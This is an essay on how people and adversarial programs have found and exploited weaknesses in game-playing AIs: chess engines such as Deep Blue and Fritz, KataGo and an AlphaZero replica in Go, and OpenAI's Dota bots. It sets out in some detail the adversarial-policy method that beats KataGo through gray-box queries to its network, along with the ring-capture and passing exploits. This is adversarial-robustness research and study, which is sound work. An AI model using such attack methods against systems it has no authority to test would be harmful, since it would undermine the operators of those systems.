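Kasparov first played Deep Blue itself in February 1996, over six games, and lost the first. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, report that he then studied the program's play, identified weaknesses in it, and won three of the other five games and drew two, winning the match 4–2. He learned about the program from the match itself, so he had only a handful of games to learn from, and each took an evening and risked a point. Most observers thought he was getting stronger as the match went on and expected him to win the rematch comfortably.

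*Deep Blue rediscovered* (Sadler, 2024) lists how the machine had changed by May 1997. IBM doubled the number of chess chips, made each one faster, and expanded the scoring formula from 6,400 features to 8,000. According to Murray Campbell, one of the designers, the team worked more on the formula than on speed. It wrote software to tune the formula automatically and built display tools that let a grandmaster analyse positions together with a smaller version of the machine.

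That grandmaster was Benjamin, whom IBM had hired full-time in August 1996. Someone who knows how to beat computers also knows what to repair in them. Schaeffer and Plaat, both computer scientists who worked on game programs, thought the biggest improvements were in the very positions that computers had a reputation for playing badly.

Kasparov had seen almost nothing of the new Deep Blue before the match. IBM's team prepared in secret, and outsiders knew only that the machine had a new chip and that Benjamin was working on the program. A smaller version, Deep Blue Junior, had toured the country for exhibition games, but IBM did not give Kasparov the new machine's games, and the team could change it between rounds. He therefore relied on what he knew about chess programs in general. He planned to avoid early clashes, play slowly and wait for positional mistakes, and he did not believe that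 Deep Blue could be much better than commercial programs.

This worked in the first game, which Kasparov won by giving up a rook for a bishop, a pawn and lasting positional advantages. In the second, he chose a passive, closed opening, in which Deep Blue was supposed to be weak, but it outplayed him. He resigned in a position that analysts soon found to be a draw. The next three games were drawn. In the sixth, he made a well-known opening mistake on his seventh move and lost in 19 moves, so Deep Blue won the match 3½–2½.

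Schaeffer and Plaat think that Kasparov simply played two moves in the wrong order. Kasparov later gave another explanation, quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*. He knew that his move invited White to sacrifice a knight, but he thought that a computer would not give up a piece without seeing a definite gain, and that this line was not in Deep Blue's opening book. The sacrifice was in the book, and Deep Blue played it at once. If his account is right, his rule about computers was sound, but it failed against Deep Blue because of one book entry, which he could have found with a copy of the book.

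### The dispute over the 1997 match

Kasparov complained above all about the information he was denied. Writing in *Time* soon after the match, he said that IBM had controlled the site and the playing conditions, had been unwilling to give him printouts of Deep Blue's calculations, and still had not given him the complete set he had asked for. During the match he also suggested that a person might have intervened in the second game. He could not understand how a computer had found a quiet bishop move that he thought only the best players would find, and then missed what he called an easy draw. He demanded a ten-game rematch with an independent organiser, and wanted the logs of ten Deep Blue games beforehand. He also wrote that the loss was his own fault because he had accepted the conditions.

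The Deep Blue team rejected the accusation, and Campbell admitted he was livid about it. The team believed the machine played better because they had improved it, mainly its judgement of positions. Benjamin said the second game was real chess and not "computer chess". IBM turned down the rematch and retired the machine.

Schaeffer and Plaat, who belonged to neither side, found nothing suspicious in the bishop move. Deep Blue had spent about fifteen minutes on it instead of the usual three. It had been about to win material with its queen, but a deeper search showed that this would give Kasparov a lot in return. The bishop move kept the gains without that drawback. These lines were within the search horizon, but the drawing line that both players missed was a few ply beyond it. A deep but limited search should produce this mixture of a strong move and a missed draw, which looked human to Kasparov.

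They had more sympathy with Kasparov's other complaint, that IBM was both his opponent and the sponsor, so IBM paid even the neutral officials. They also noted that the same arrangement had not bothered him in 1996, when he won.

### Matches played with a copy of the program

The next challengers negotiated for access to the program itself, which Kasparov had lacked. For Kramnik's October 2002 match with Deep Fritz in Bahrain, the program's makers had to freeze its code several months in advance and give him that exact version, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kramnik versus Deep Fritz 2002*. During the match, the team could adjust only the program's preferences among openings. Laight (2001), in *BrainsinBahrain website replies to Kasparovchess website questions*, reproduces the organisers' earlier terms, which also let the team add up to ten ply of new opening moves after each game.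 Since Fritz displays its evaluation as it searches, Kramnik effectively had gray-box access, with as many private queries as he had time for.

Kramnik led 3–1 at halfway. *20 years ago* (Kohlmeyer, 2022) quotes Frans Morsch, one of Fritz's programmers, as saying after the third game that "we've invariably got positions on the board that Kramnik wanted". In each of the first three games the players exchanged queens by the ninth move, which leaves fewer of the sharp tactics that computers excel at. In the last four games they never did so before move 33. Adjusting the opening book was enough to change the kind of game Kramnik got. He was also tired and playing in fierce heat. He blundered away a piece in the fifth game, made an unsound sacrifice in the sixth, and drew the match 4–4.

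Kasparov played the Israeli program Deep Junior on looser terms in January and February 2003. The rules in ChessBase's *Man vs Computer* (2003) gave him a roughly six-month-old copy of the program and let the programmers change anything between games. The logs of the machine's calculations went to the arbiter and a rules committee, who had to keep them confidential.

Kasparov won the first game. Shay Bushinsky, one of Junior's two programmers, said afterwards in ChessBase's *Kasparov knows more about Deep Junior than we do* (2003) that the team then felt everything had to change. In the third game, Junior escaped from a position like the one it had lost in the first, and won. The team also made a change that stopped the program repeating a pawn move from the second game. Bushinsky said they had underestimated how much the old copy would help Kasparov, particularly in the openings. He said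 they had kept the first game's evaluations from Kasparov because it would have been very useful to him to know when king safety began to affect Junior's evaluations. The match ended 3–3.

In November 2003 Kasparov played four games against X3D Fritz, another version of Fritz. At the opening ceremony he compared beating it to destroying the Death Star in *Star Wars* by finding its one weak spot (ChessBase, 2003). He lost the second game through a one-move blunder. He won the third by blocking the position, after which the program never found anything useful to do, and the match ended 2–2. General knowledge of how chess programs play was evidently still enough to win a game in 2003.

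The English grandmaster Michael Adams had the least information about his opponent. He played Hydra, a machine built on special hardware, in London in June 2005. According to ChessBase's *Adams vs Hydra*, he could not get a copy of the program to study at home, and Hydra had not played much chess. Chess Scotland (2005) observed that he also did not try an anti-computer style. He drew one game and lost five.

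Kramnik had the best terms of all when he played Deep Fritz again, in Bonn in November and December 2006, and could not have been caught out as Kasparov said he was in 1997. He received the latest version of the program many months ahead, according to *Thirty years! Happy Birthday Fritz (6.1)* (Friedel, 2022). The match rules, printed in ChessPro's *Kramnik*, also entitled him to the final version by 1 October, eight weeks before the first game. After that, the Fritz team could correct bugs and obvious errors but add no chess knowledge, and had to report every change in writing. Kramnik's team could copy the engine from the tournament machine at any time and received a printout of its analysis after each game. While Fritz was playing from its opening book, a screen showed Kramnik the book's moves and how strongly the program favoured each.

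Kramnik lost 4–2. The Fritz team had expected him to lock up the pawns and had prepared for that. They even skipped computer tournaments to concentrate on it, because another computer would not play that way. In the second game, Kramnik overlooked a checkmate in one move in a drawn position.

| Match | What the human had to study | Score (human first) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kasparov–Deep Blue, 1996 | The match games, as he played them | 4–2 |
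| Kasparov–Deep Blue, 1997 | The 1996 games, by an older version; team free to alter the machine between games | 2½–3½ |
| Kramnik–Deep Fritz, 2002 | Exact copy, frozen several months ahead; team could adjust only the openings | 4–4 |
| Kasparov–Deep Junior, 2003 | Copy about six months old; team free to alter the program between games | 3–3 |
| Kasparov–X3D Fritz, 2003 | Terms unclear, but other versions of Fritz were on sale | 2–2 |
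| Adams–Hydra, 2005 | No copy and few published games | ½–5½ |
| Kramnik–Deep Fritz, 2006 | Copy many months ahead, final version eight weeks ahead, opening book visible during play | 2–4 |

### Luck, strength and blunders

Players who had a copy of the program scored between 33% and 50%. The two who clearly had neither a copy nor recent games, Kasparov in 1997 and Adams, scored 42% and 8%. These scores fit only loosely with the idea that access helps, and Kasparov achieved the best score in 1996, when he had no copy.

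Six games are too few to settle much. Suppose that the two sides are equally strong and draw half their games. A six-game match then works like twelve tosses of a fair coin, with half a point for each head, and a given side would win 39% of matches by luck alone. Kasparov's score against Deep Blue fell by a point and a half from 1996 to 1997. If the two had been equally strong in both years, a drop at least that large would still have happened about 15% of the time. Only Adams's result is hard to attribute to luck, since a player equal to Hydra would score half a point or less in about one match in 300. Hydra was clearly the better player that week, but the result doesn't show how much a copy of the program would have helped Adams.

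Single blunders also decided matches. If Kasparov had played on in the second game in 1997 and drawn it, he would have tied the match, assuming the other results stayed the same. Kramnik resigned the sixth game in 2002 in a position that analysts later thought he might have drawn, and a draw would have won him the match. Access to a program can help a player find positions that the program handles badly, but it doesn't stop him from overlooking a checkmate after hours of play.

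The largest problem is that the engines kept getting stronger. Kramnik's two matches come closest to holding access constant, and his terms were if anything better in 2006, yet his score fell from 50% in 2002 to 33%. Fritz examined about 3.5 million positions a second in 2002 and, according to Doggers in *Kramnik-Deep Fritz starts today*, about 8 million in 2006. The program had also improved. Good access did not make up for the difference, although one of Kramnik's two losses in 2006 came from the overlooked checkmate.

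How much having a copy of Deep Fritz helped Kramnik in 2002 depends on how strong Deep Blue had been. While preparing for the match, he went through Deep Blue's 1997 games against Kasparov with Fritz running on a laptop. In his foreword to Müller and Schaeffer's book, he recalls that Fritz chose the same move as Deep Blue nine times out of ten in positions that needed deep calculation, and usually a slightly better one in quieter positions. If he is right, he drew with a stronger machine than the one that beat Kasparov, which suggests that his months with a copy were valuable. Kasparov disagreed, saying in ChessBase's *Garry Kasparov begs to differ* (2002) that Deep Blue's play in some of the games had been close to perfect. Even Kramnik, though, thought Kasparov was much the stronger player and had lost because he lost his nerve, not because of secrecy.

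Kasparov had also misjudged his opponent, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of secrecy. He later said that after the 1996 match he gave his own play too much credit and Deep Blue's poor play too little. Schaeffer and Plaat blame his loss on poor preparation and openings that he rarely played. Secrecy explains some of this, because a few weeks with the real machine would have corrected his idea of its strength. But a more cautious player with equally little access might have stuck to his usual openings and done better.

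The programmers' accounts are better evidence than the scores. Bushinsky and Morsch said that a player who had practised against the program could choose openings that led to positions it handled badly. Having just drawn their matches, they had a reason to exaggerate their opponents' advantages, but their explanation was specific. The order of the results also fits it. In 2002 Kramnik took three points from the first four games and one from the last four. Against Deep Junior, Kasparov took 1½ points from the first two games and 1½ from the other four. Both players did best before the programmers had reacted, though fatigue could account for much of Kramnik's decline.

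The matches suggest that knowing the type of program, which anyone could learn in an afternoon, was enough to beat strong programs into the 1990s. Having a copy also gave players specific openings and a realistic idea of the opponent, but this helped less when the other side could respond. Seven matches are too few to measure how much a copy helped. That would have required players of equal strength to face the same frozen program over hundreds of games, some with a copy and some without.

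### Anti-computer play today

General anti-computer tactics kept working a little longer in fast games. In 2008 the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then one of the strongest programs, in a three-minute game by blocking the position and waiting. Kramnik estimated that people no longer had a chance in serious games by around 2010.

Engines in 2026 are far stronger still, and many no longer have the weakness Levy exploited. Older engines scored a position with a hand-written formula that counted pieces and a list of features, so a slow plan could improve the position without improving its score. A neural network like AlphaZero's can score the position higher long before the plan wins anything. These engines play slow, strategic chess at least as well as people do.

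An engine that, like AlphaZero, concentrates its search on a few promising lines is more likely to make the opposite mistake and overlook a short forced sequence that starts with an unlikely move. Levy's advice would lead a player into the positions the engine handles best. In chess, such an engine also calculates so well that an unaided person cannot expect to find such a sequence during a game, and people looking for faults in these engines now usually use another program to search for them.

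## Searching with live queries: the attacks on Go engines

The best-documented search of this kind targeted KataGo, a Go engine. In 2022 Wang and colleagues trained a program to beat it without using any human games or any hint of what KataGo's faults might be. According to *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), the team's summary for general readers, KataGo is stronger than AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. The researchers chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

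In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the stones never move. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. When a player fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A player can also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. In these matches, each player scored one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty point that only their stones enclosed.

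### How the adversary searches

The adversary plays by the same rules as any other player, but it also has gray-box access to a frozen copy of KataGo. It uses the copy's move probabilities both during training and when choosing moves.

The adversary trains much like KataGo did, except that it plays against KataGo instead of itself. It learns only from positions where it is to move, because the goal is to exploit KataGo rather than copy it. Its network starts with random parameters and at first loses almost every game. It can still learn from those losses because the training method, reused from KataGo, also has the network predict details such as who will end up owning each point.

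The main change is in how the adversary looks ahead. An ordinary engine assumes that its opponent will choose moves as it would itself. The adversary asks KataGo's network instead. Where the adversary is to move, the search follows the move c with the highest value of

$$\bar{V}(c) + \alpha\,\hat{\pi}(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

Here V̄(c) is the average estimated result of the continuations examined after c, and π̂(c) is the probability that the adversary's own network gives to c. S is the number of positions examined so far from this point, and S(c) is the number that follow c. The second term shrinks as the search spends more time on a move, which shifts the search towards moves it has examined less, and the constant α sets the term's weight. When it is KataGo's turn, the search samples a reply from the probabilities given by KataGo's network. A move that any competent player would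 punish can therefore score well in the search if KataGo is unlikely to punish it.

This takes an enormous number of queries. A game against KataGo on a full-size board typically lasts about 350 moves. The adversary makes half of them and examines 600 positions before each, or roughly 100,000 positions a game. The stronger of the two attacks below trained on about a million games, some of them on smaller boards, so it probably queried KataGo's network tens of billions of times, which nobody could do through a public Go server.

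An adversary that lost every game would have little to learn from, so the researchers started it on weaker opponents. KataGo's developers have published the networks from its whole training history. For the stronger attack, the adversary first faced a very early network and moved on to a later one each time it won more than half its games. Once it could beat the strongest network playing without search, the researchers let that network search, starting at 2 visits per move and ending at 131,072. The full 28-stage schedule relied on old versions of the target and on control over how much the target searched, neither of which a player on a website would have.

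### The passing attack

The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained takes one corner of the board and scatters stones around the rest, where KataGo is far stronger. KataGo could capture these stray stones at any time, but it passes instead, as if the game were already won. The adversary passes too, which ends the game. The adversary's corner counts in full, but KataGo gets no points for large empty areas that still contain enemy stones, so it loses.

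This adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search, a version about as strong as a top-100 European player. In another 250 games that the researchers examined closely, KataGo passed and lost in 247 and won the three in which it did not pass. After KataGo's last move in these games, its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and predicted an average winning margin of 134 points, when it was one pass away from losing by 86 points.

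Some Go players objected that this was a quirk of the rules. People would agree at the end of the game that the stray stones were dead and remove them, and KataGo would win. KataGo might have passed because it had learned this custom or been set to follow it. Wang and colleagues answer that they had switched off KataGo's options for human-style play, and that no version of the rules was more common in its training than the one they used. KataGo therefore made a real mistake under familiar rules. Still, a flaw that depends on a scoring convention is weak evidence of how KataGo handles a fight.

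The researchers then changed KataGo's code so that it could not pass while it still had a legal move outside its own secure territory. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, they did this to force their method to find a more interesting attack. The patched version won all 1,000 of its games against the passing adversary. Because the researchers could edit the program around the network, they could close this blind spot and search for another.

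### The cyclic attack

The second search produced an adversary that wins by capturing a large ring of KataGo's stones. In one typical game against KataGo at 1,600 visits, the adversary placed a small group that looked doomed around move 20, and KataGo surrounded it. The surrounding stones linked up into a ring. Starting at move 74, the adversary spent more than a hundred moves building a wall around them. The ring now had enemy stones both inside and outside it and was running short of liberties. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved it with a simple move that a player with a few months' experience might have found. It played elsewhere and lost the ring and the game.

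KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. In most games, the estimate stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, and often until the last move.

| | Passing attack | Cyclic attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training games | About 92,000 | 1.01 million |
| Computing time, in days on one V100 chip | 20 | 2,223 |
| Share of KataGo's own training compute | 0.13% | 14% |
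| Wins against KataGo without search | 99.9% | 100% |
| Wins at 4,096 visits | Fails from 32 visits up | 97.3% |
| Wins at 1 million visits | – | 82% |
| Wins at 10 million visits | – | 72% |

KataGo is already stronger than any person at about 128 visits per move. At 10 million, it needs more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The researchers could run only 50 games at that setting, so the attack's true win rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 83%. They also took five positions from games KataGo had lost at 1 million visits, each marking its last chance to win, and let it search 1 billion visits. It chose a losing move in all five.

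The cyclic adversary played less than 2% as many training games as KataGo but used 14% as much compute, because its later opponents searched heavily. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's compute, already won 94% of its games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits, compared with 95.7% for the final version.

The attack changed during training. A Go expert on the team examined games from each stage and found no consistent strategy in the earliest ones. About 40% of the way through, the adversary was attacking large groups of any shape that were short of liberties. These traps usually closed in a single move, so KataGo lost to them when it played without search but almost never at 4,096 visits. Rings became the main target around the halfway point. The adversary did not regularly set traps that a searching opponent would miss until near the end. KataGo's last chance to escape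 came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture in 25 wins by an earlier version, compared with 8.4 moves in 25 wins by the final version against KataGo at 10 million visits. Each increase in KataGo's search revealed which traps no longer worked, and the adversary could adjust, which a fixed set of records would not have allowed.

### Why KataGo misjudges rings

KataGo's creator, David Wu, attributes the weakness to how its network passes information around the board. The network is convolutional, so each layer combines information only from neighbouring points. To count the liberties of a large group, it has to relay partial counts from stone to stone over many layers. At one stone, for example, it might in effect take a count of three liberties from the east, add the stone's own liberty and pass a count of four to the west.

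If the group branches like a tree, every message eventually reaches an end and the total is correct. In a ring, the count can travel all the way round and include the same liberties again, so a ring with six liberties can appear to have twelve and look safe. To avoid this, the network would have to track which stones it had already counted, which is harder to learn. Small rings cause no trouble, because a few layers can cover the whole shape and such rings are common in games.

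Wu estimated that less than 0.1% of games naturally produce a large ring that is not already safe for some other reason. In professional play, a notable case comes up only once every few years. A counting method that fails on rings would therefore work in more than 99.9% of games, so training did little to correct it.

He was more than 70% confident that this was broadly right, and his best evidence came from editing positions. When he broke the ring but left the stones inside it surrounded, KataGo judged the position correctly. Wang and colleagues also found pairs of positions that differed by one stone but had the same correct move and almost the same score. Many versions of KataGo rated the two positions very differently because only one contained a complete ring.

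The team later trained a Go engine that uses a vision transformer, a type of network that can connect distant points directly instead of relaying information between neighbours. They estimated that the engine was just short of superhuman, and *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that it was still vulnerable to the cyclic attack. Relaying counts between neighbours therefore can't be the whole cause of the weakness. The shortage of rings in the training games remains a plausible cause, since it would affect either type of network.

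### What a more accurate model of the target is worth

When the adversary looks ahead, it samples KataGo's replies directly from KataGo's network. This method predicts KataGo well when it plays without search, but with search KataGo often chooses a different move. Wang and colleagues therefore built a version that runs KataGo's own search at each of KataGo's turns in the lookahead. This version predicts a searching KataGo much better, but it multiplies the adversary's computation by the number of visits KataGo uses.

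In the passing attack against KataGo at 8 visits, the adversary won 15% of its games when it predicted KataGo's moves from the network alone and 88% when it simulated KataGo's search. Giving the network-only version more search of its own did not help, so the gain came from predicting KataGo better and not just from using more computing power. But when KataGo used 16 visits, the version that simulated its search won only 8%.

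An early version of the cyclic adversary also did better with accurate simulation, but the final version did not, at least up to 128 visits, the most the researchers could practically test. The final version had trained against KataGo at up to 131,072 visits and was already winning nearly every game. It had probably learned traps that work whether or not KataGo searches.

A better model of KataGo might still help the adversary against much deeper search. The adversary lost nine of 50 games against KataGo at 1 million visits. The team's expert found that in five of those losses it had been in a winning position, having created and trapped a ring, but then let KataGo break out. The researchers replayed the adversary's last chance in each of the five games while simulating some of KataGo's search. The adversary found the right move in two of the five positions with 10 simulated visits, and in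 all five with 100,000. Winning those five games would have raised its score from 82% to 92%.

Both versions need the same level of access, a copy of KataGo that the adversary can run, so comparing them measures only the benefit of using that copy more thoroughly. To measure the benefit of having a copy, the researchers would have had to train another adversary that could play KataGo but not consult its network. They suggest that such an adversary could train its own model to predict KataGo's moves from the games between them. They did not test this, and they expected it to need more than the tens of millions of observations that similar attacks on simulated robots had used.

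### The attack on an AlphaZero replica

Timbers and colleagues ran a similar attack at about the same time, on a private reconstruction of AlphaZero. Their adversary also consulted the target's network when looking ahead, and the target examined 800 positions per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that the target's strength was between that of a top-300 human player and slightly above that of the best human player, so it was weaker than KataGo at 4,096 visits.

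Timbers and colleagues trained two versions of the target. The first won about 77% of its games against the second but was easier to exploit. It lost about 40% of its games to an adversary trained against it, compared with 20% for the second. A developer who chose the winner of their head-to-head games would have picked the more vulnerable version.

In these runs the adversary faced the target at full strength from the start. The researchers then tried a curriculum in which the target began with one simulation per move and worked up to 800 in seven stages, and they report that the adversary's win rate rose to around 90%. Wang and colleagues read the same graph as showing 90% against a target without search and 65% at 800 simulations. Even 65% is well above 20 or 40%. The targets and method were otherwise the same, although the staged adversary may also have trained for longer. Being able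 to turn down the target's search seems to have helped a great deal, and an adversary that could only play the finished system could not have done this.

Timbers and colleagues also note that their method does not strictly need the target's move probabilities. If the target returned only its chosen moves, an adversary could estimate the probabilities by submitting the same position many times and counting the moves, or by training a model to predict them. A poor prediction would weaken the attack, but the researchers did not measure by how much.

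### What the weights might add

Neither team used gradients, so these experiments do not measure what an adversary would gain from having the weights. Wang and colleagues chose not to use KataGo's weights in their main attacks, and used them only afterwards to study why the cyclic attack worked.

In one side experiment, an adversary started from the weights of an early KataGo network instead of random values. It learned to beat the patched KataGo in a different way. Go has standoffs in which whoever moves first loses their stones, so both players should leave them alone. The patched KataGo often could not pass and had to make the losing move. The adversary was exploiting a fault in the patch, and it lost to the original KataGo. This was a single run without a matching run from random weights, so it is weak evidence that the starting weights led to a different kind of exploit. It also doesn't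 show whether those weights made the search more efficient.

### Three years of public games

KataGo came out in 2019, and amateurs and professionals played against it and used it to analyse games. Its training games are public, and the version that Wang and colleagues attacked had learned from about 57 million of them. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited either flaw before.

A shortage of examples is unlikely to be the full explanation. If large rings occurred in only one training game in 100,000, the collection would still contain more than 500 such games. But the same network played both sides, so if it wrongly judged a ring to be safe, neither side had a reason to attack or defend it. Many of these games probably ended with no visible mistake in the record, even when the network had misjudged the ring.

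People had already noticed part of the problem. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a Go forum discussion, Wu, writing as lightvector, recalled that the weakness with rings was first discovered in about 2020 or 2021, and that other engines he tested at the time shared it. *Updates and a New Run*, Jane Street's progress report on KataGo's training, also listed blind spots for unusual shapes among the known weaknesses of superhuman engines. Wang and colleagues learned of the problem with rings only after their adversary had found it. Nobody seems to have known that a player could produce such rings on purpose, game after game, and win with them.

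Perhaps nobody had seriously looked for these flaws. Most people who use KataGo want to learn from it or improve their own game, and have little reason to spend months trying to break it. The cyclic attack took the equivalent of six years on a single V100, a data-centre chip, which is far beyond a hobbyist's budget. But the passing attack took only about three weeks on one, and nobody had reported that flaw either, so computing time alone can't explain why people missed it. One reason may be that the passing attack works only against KataGo with little or no search, which is not how most people run it.

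Some people did look for weaknesses. Players knew that several engines misread long chases across the board and certain very complicated openings, and Wu had added special code or training to KataGo to deal with both. Others found a game that an engine had lost and beat the engine by repeating the key moves. One of the researchers, Michael Dennis, built a position by hand in which Black can win with a simple strategy, yet KataGo loses 40% of the time as Black against itself. That position inspired the project, but it looks nothing like a real game, and an opponent was unlikely to reach it. These efforts found individual errors and repeatable sequences, but not a general method of beating KataGo when it searched deeply.

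KataGo's history is therefore good evidence that years of ordinary use can leave a serious blind spot unexploited, but weaker evidence about what a determined adversary could have learned from the game records alone. In a fair test, a second team would have had the 57 million games and the same computing budget, but no copy of KataGo.

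## Learning from records of a successful attack

The program that beats KataGo by capturing rings of stones played about a million training games to learn how. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the research team, studied records of its games and learned to beat KataGo the same way without a computer's help.

An adversary with ordinary records has to work out which situations make the target fail. A record of a successful attack supplies that knowledge because someone else has already done the search. With several records of the same attack, the adversary can also rule out the features that vary and focus on the shared ones, which may be essential.

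An attack record shows someone exploiting the failure. A large enough collection of ordinary games might contain the same failure by chance, but nothing would mark it, just as nothing marked the rings that KataGo probably misjudged in its own training games.

### Pelrine's games

Pelrine had studied the program's games but used no other computer help, according to *Human games*, a page from FAR AI, the research group behind the attack. His main opponent was JBXKata005, a customised KataGo that was then the strongest bot available on the public server KGS. He won 14 of 15 games. In the other, he captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

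He also won after giving the bot head starts of three, five and nine stones. With nine extra stones, a top professional would beat almost any opponent, human or machine.

Pelrine learned a plan rather than a list of moves. Like the program, he lures the engine into forming a ring around a small group of his stones and then surrounds the ring, while holding enough of the rest of the board that capturing the ring wins the game. In a game against KataGo at 100,000 visits, he had his inner group in place by move 36 and had surrounded the ring by move 122. KataGo resigned at move 210.

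That version of KataGo was newer than the one the program had trained against, and probably at least as strong. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, a different engine, at 100,000 visits, and won six of nine games against it at 4,096. The program won only eight of 132 games against Leela Zero, at up to 40,000 visits, because it kept predicting KataGo's moves instead of Leela Zero's. The settings differ too much for a direct comparison, but Pelrine seems to have adapted the attack to a new opponent better than the program did.

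Fifteen games is a small sample, but a player with an even chance in each would win 14 or more only about once in 2,000 attempts. Even top professionals normally lose to engines at these settings, so Pelrine's skill alone can't explain the result. But he knew more than a stranger with the same records would, because he had analysed the attack for the team and studied how much search KataGo needed to avoid the traps.

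### How far other players copied the attack

Players outside the team had only the published games and each other's advice. In the forum discussion *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*, one participant reduced the games to a few diagrams and a rule to surround the ring from inside and outside. The same person added that getting KataGo to build a ring was a separate question. A second player got a KataGo bot to let a large group die but still lost, having neglected the rest of the board. A third reported beating a KataGo bot that was limited to 50 playouts, a measure of search similar to visits. At that setting, KataGo does not clearly outplay every human.

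In the forum thread where lightvector discussed the weakness, another user wrote that an intermediate amateur (5 kyu) had also made the attack work. Others mentioned seeing it on the Fox server and against bots on the AI-Sensei site. Nobody counted the failures, so these reports show that ordinary players could sometimes copy the attack, but not how often they succeeded.

Wang and colleagues report that people independently reproduced the attack against KataGo, ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai. But using it against an engine at full strength takes a good player. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an article that explains the method, warns readers that they "probably can't" do it themselves. The article rates Pelrine at about 6-dan amateur, comparable to an International Master in chess.

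### Attacks that people found hard to copy

KataGo's developers later added ring positions to its training, and the researchers trained new programs to beat the updated versions. Pelrine studied those games too, with less success. In the results below, from FAR AI's *Positional adversarial training*, Pelrine always played against KataGo's December 2023 version.

| Attack | Program's win rate | Pelrine's results |
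| --- | --- | --- |
| "Gift" | 91% at 512 visits | Won at 1 visit; several failures at 256 and 512 |
| "Continuous" ring | 65% at 4,096 visits | Won at 512 visits, after more than 20 attempts |
| "Big" ring | 56% at 65,536 visits, against a version from May 2024 | Won at 4,096 visits, on the third attempt |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. It then needs to take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids it, and a group that should have died survives. At 256 and 512 visits, Pelrine could build the right shapes and keep the rest of the board stable, but KataGo never gave away the two stones. The researchers suspect that the attack also depends on how KataGo values moves elsewhere. If KataGo rates a move elsewhere much higher, it plays there, and if it searches the local position too closely, it finds the danger. A game record doesn't include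 those values, but someone with a copy of KataGo could look them up.

The continuous attack failed repeatedly because KataGo rescued its ring at the last moment. Pelrine finally won by making a threat that also captured other valuable stones, which made the move look natural and its effect on the ring less obvious. The big-ring attack took him far fewer tries, and the researchers conclude that it is much easier for people to learn. Practice may also have helped, since he had already spent more than 20 games on the continuous attack and deliberately reused features that had worked in earlier games.

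The original ring attack was unusually easy to learn from. Tseng et al. (2025) describe it as consistent enough for people to understand it, copy it, and teach novices to defend against it. An attack record is less useful when success depends on something the record leaves out or a person can't judge precisely enough.

### Replaying a won game

An adversary can beat a program that always answers the same moves in the same way by repeating a game that someone has already won against it, without understanding why the moves work. Amir Ban, one of the programmers of the chess program Junior, wrote in *What to do against a learner* (1998) that once a program has left its opening book, it plays more or less deterministically, especially when the time allowed is fixed. If it doesn't learn from its losses, an opponent can beat it again with the same moves.

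A prepared opening line works similarly. Crafty, a chess program by Robert Hyatt, played more than 20,000 games a year on internet servers. Hyatt reported that many human opponents looked for a weak line in its opening book and played it over and over. Crafty countered this with book learning, in which a program changes how often it chooses each opening. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Book Learning*, the program can base these changes on the result of the game or on its own evaluations in the first few searches after it leaves the book.

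Such learning may only avoid the mistake without correcting it. Ban pointed out that the move a program changes after a loss is usually not the one that lost the game, and may not be a bad move at all. The later mistake remains, and a different sequence of moves might lead to it again.

Randomness also makes replaying harder. If the program repeats each of its moves with probability r, independently of the others, it repeats a line of n moves with probability

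$$P = r^n$$

With r = 0.9 and n = 30, this is about 4%, so an adversary would need about 24 games on average to get the whole line once. With r = 0.99, the line works 74% of the time. Slight randomness therefore gives little protection against a short opening trap but a lot against a game that has to go exactly right for 60 moves.

Randomness in a model's replies gives much less protection against a plan like Pelrine's, which doesn't depend on particular replies. KataGo's moves are somewhat random, and Pelrine still won nearly every game on KGS.

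### Public games against OpenAI's Dota bots

Thousands of people had a chance to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's bots for the video game Dota 2 and share what they found. The first bot, in 2017, played a one-against-one version of the game and beat several leading professionals, one of whom called it unbeatable. At that year's world championship, OpenAI then let visitors play more than 1,000 games against it and try to win by any means.

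OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes three types of method that beat the bot. Players could lead a crowd of computer-controlled soldiers around the map until the bot's tower fell, buy two items that made them faster than the bot at the start, or, with a lot of skill, hit the bot with several well-aimed attacks in the opening moments. Dot Esports reported that non-professionals had claimed all 50 prizes for beating the bot by the end of one day. The small number of methods is consistent with players copying each other, but several people may have found the same flaw separately.

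The full game has five players a side. OpenAI Five played it with a limited choice of characters and items, and beat the reigning world champions in April 2019. OpenAI had expected clever strategies to beat its earlier bot but didn't know whether any would beat OpenAI Five, so it opened the system to the public for four days.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that 3,193 teams played 7,257 games in that event, called Arena. OpenAI Five lost 42 games, or 0.6%, to 29 different teams. Its opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, some of them before play had really started. Excluding the abandoned games, it lost about 1%.

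Humans first beat OpenAI's Dota 2 bots after 459 games, a little over six hours into the event, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. One team eventually won ten games in a row, nearly a quarter of all human wins. Its players avoided team fights, attacked different parts of the map, cut off the soldiers advancing on their base, and used invisibility, which the bots handled badly. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes this strategy and the Reddit threads and Discord servers where players exchanged ideas for beating the bots.

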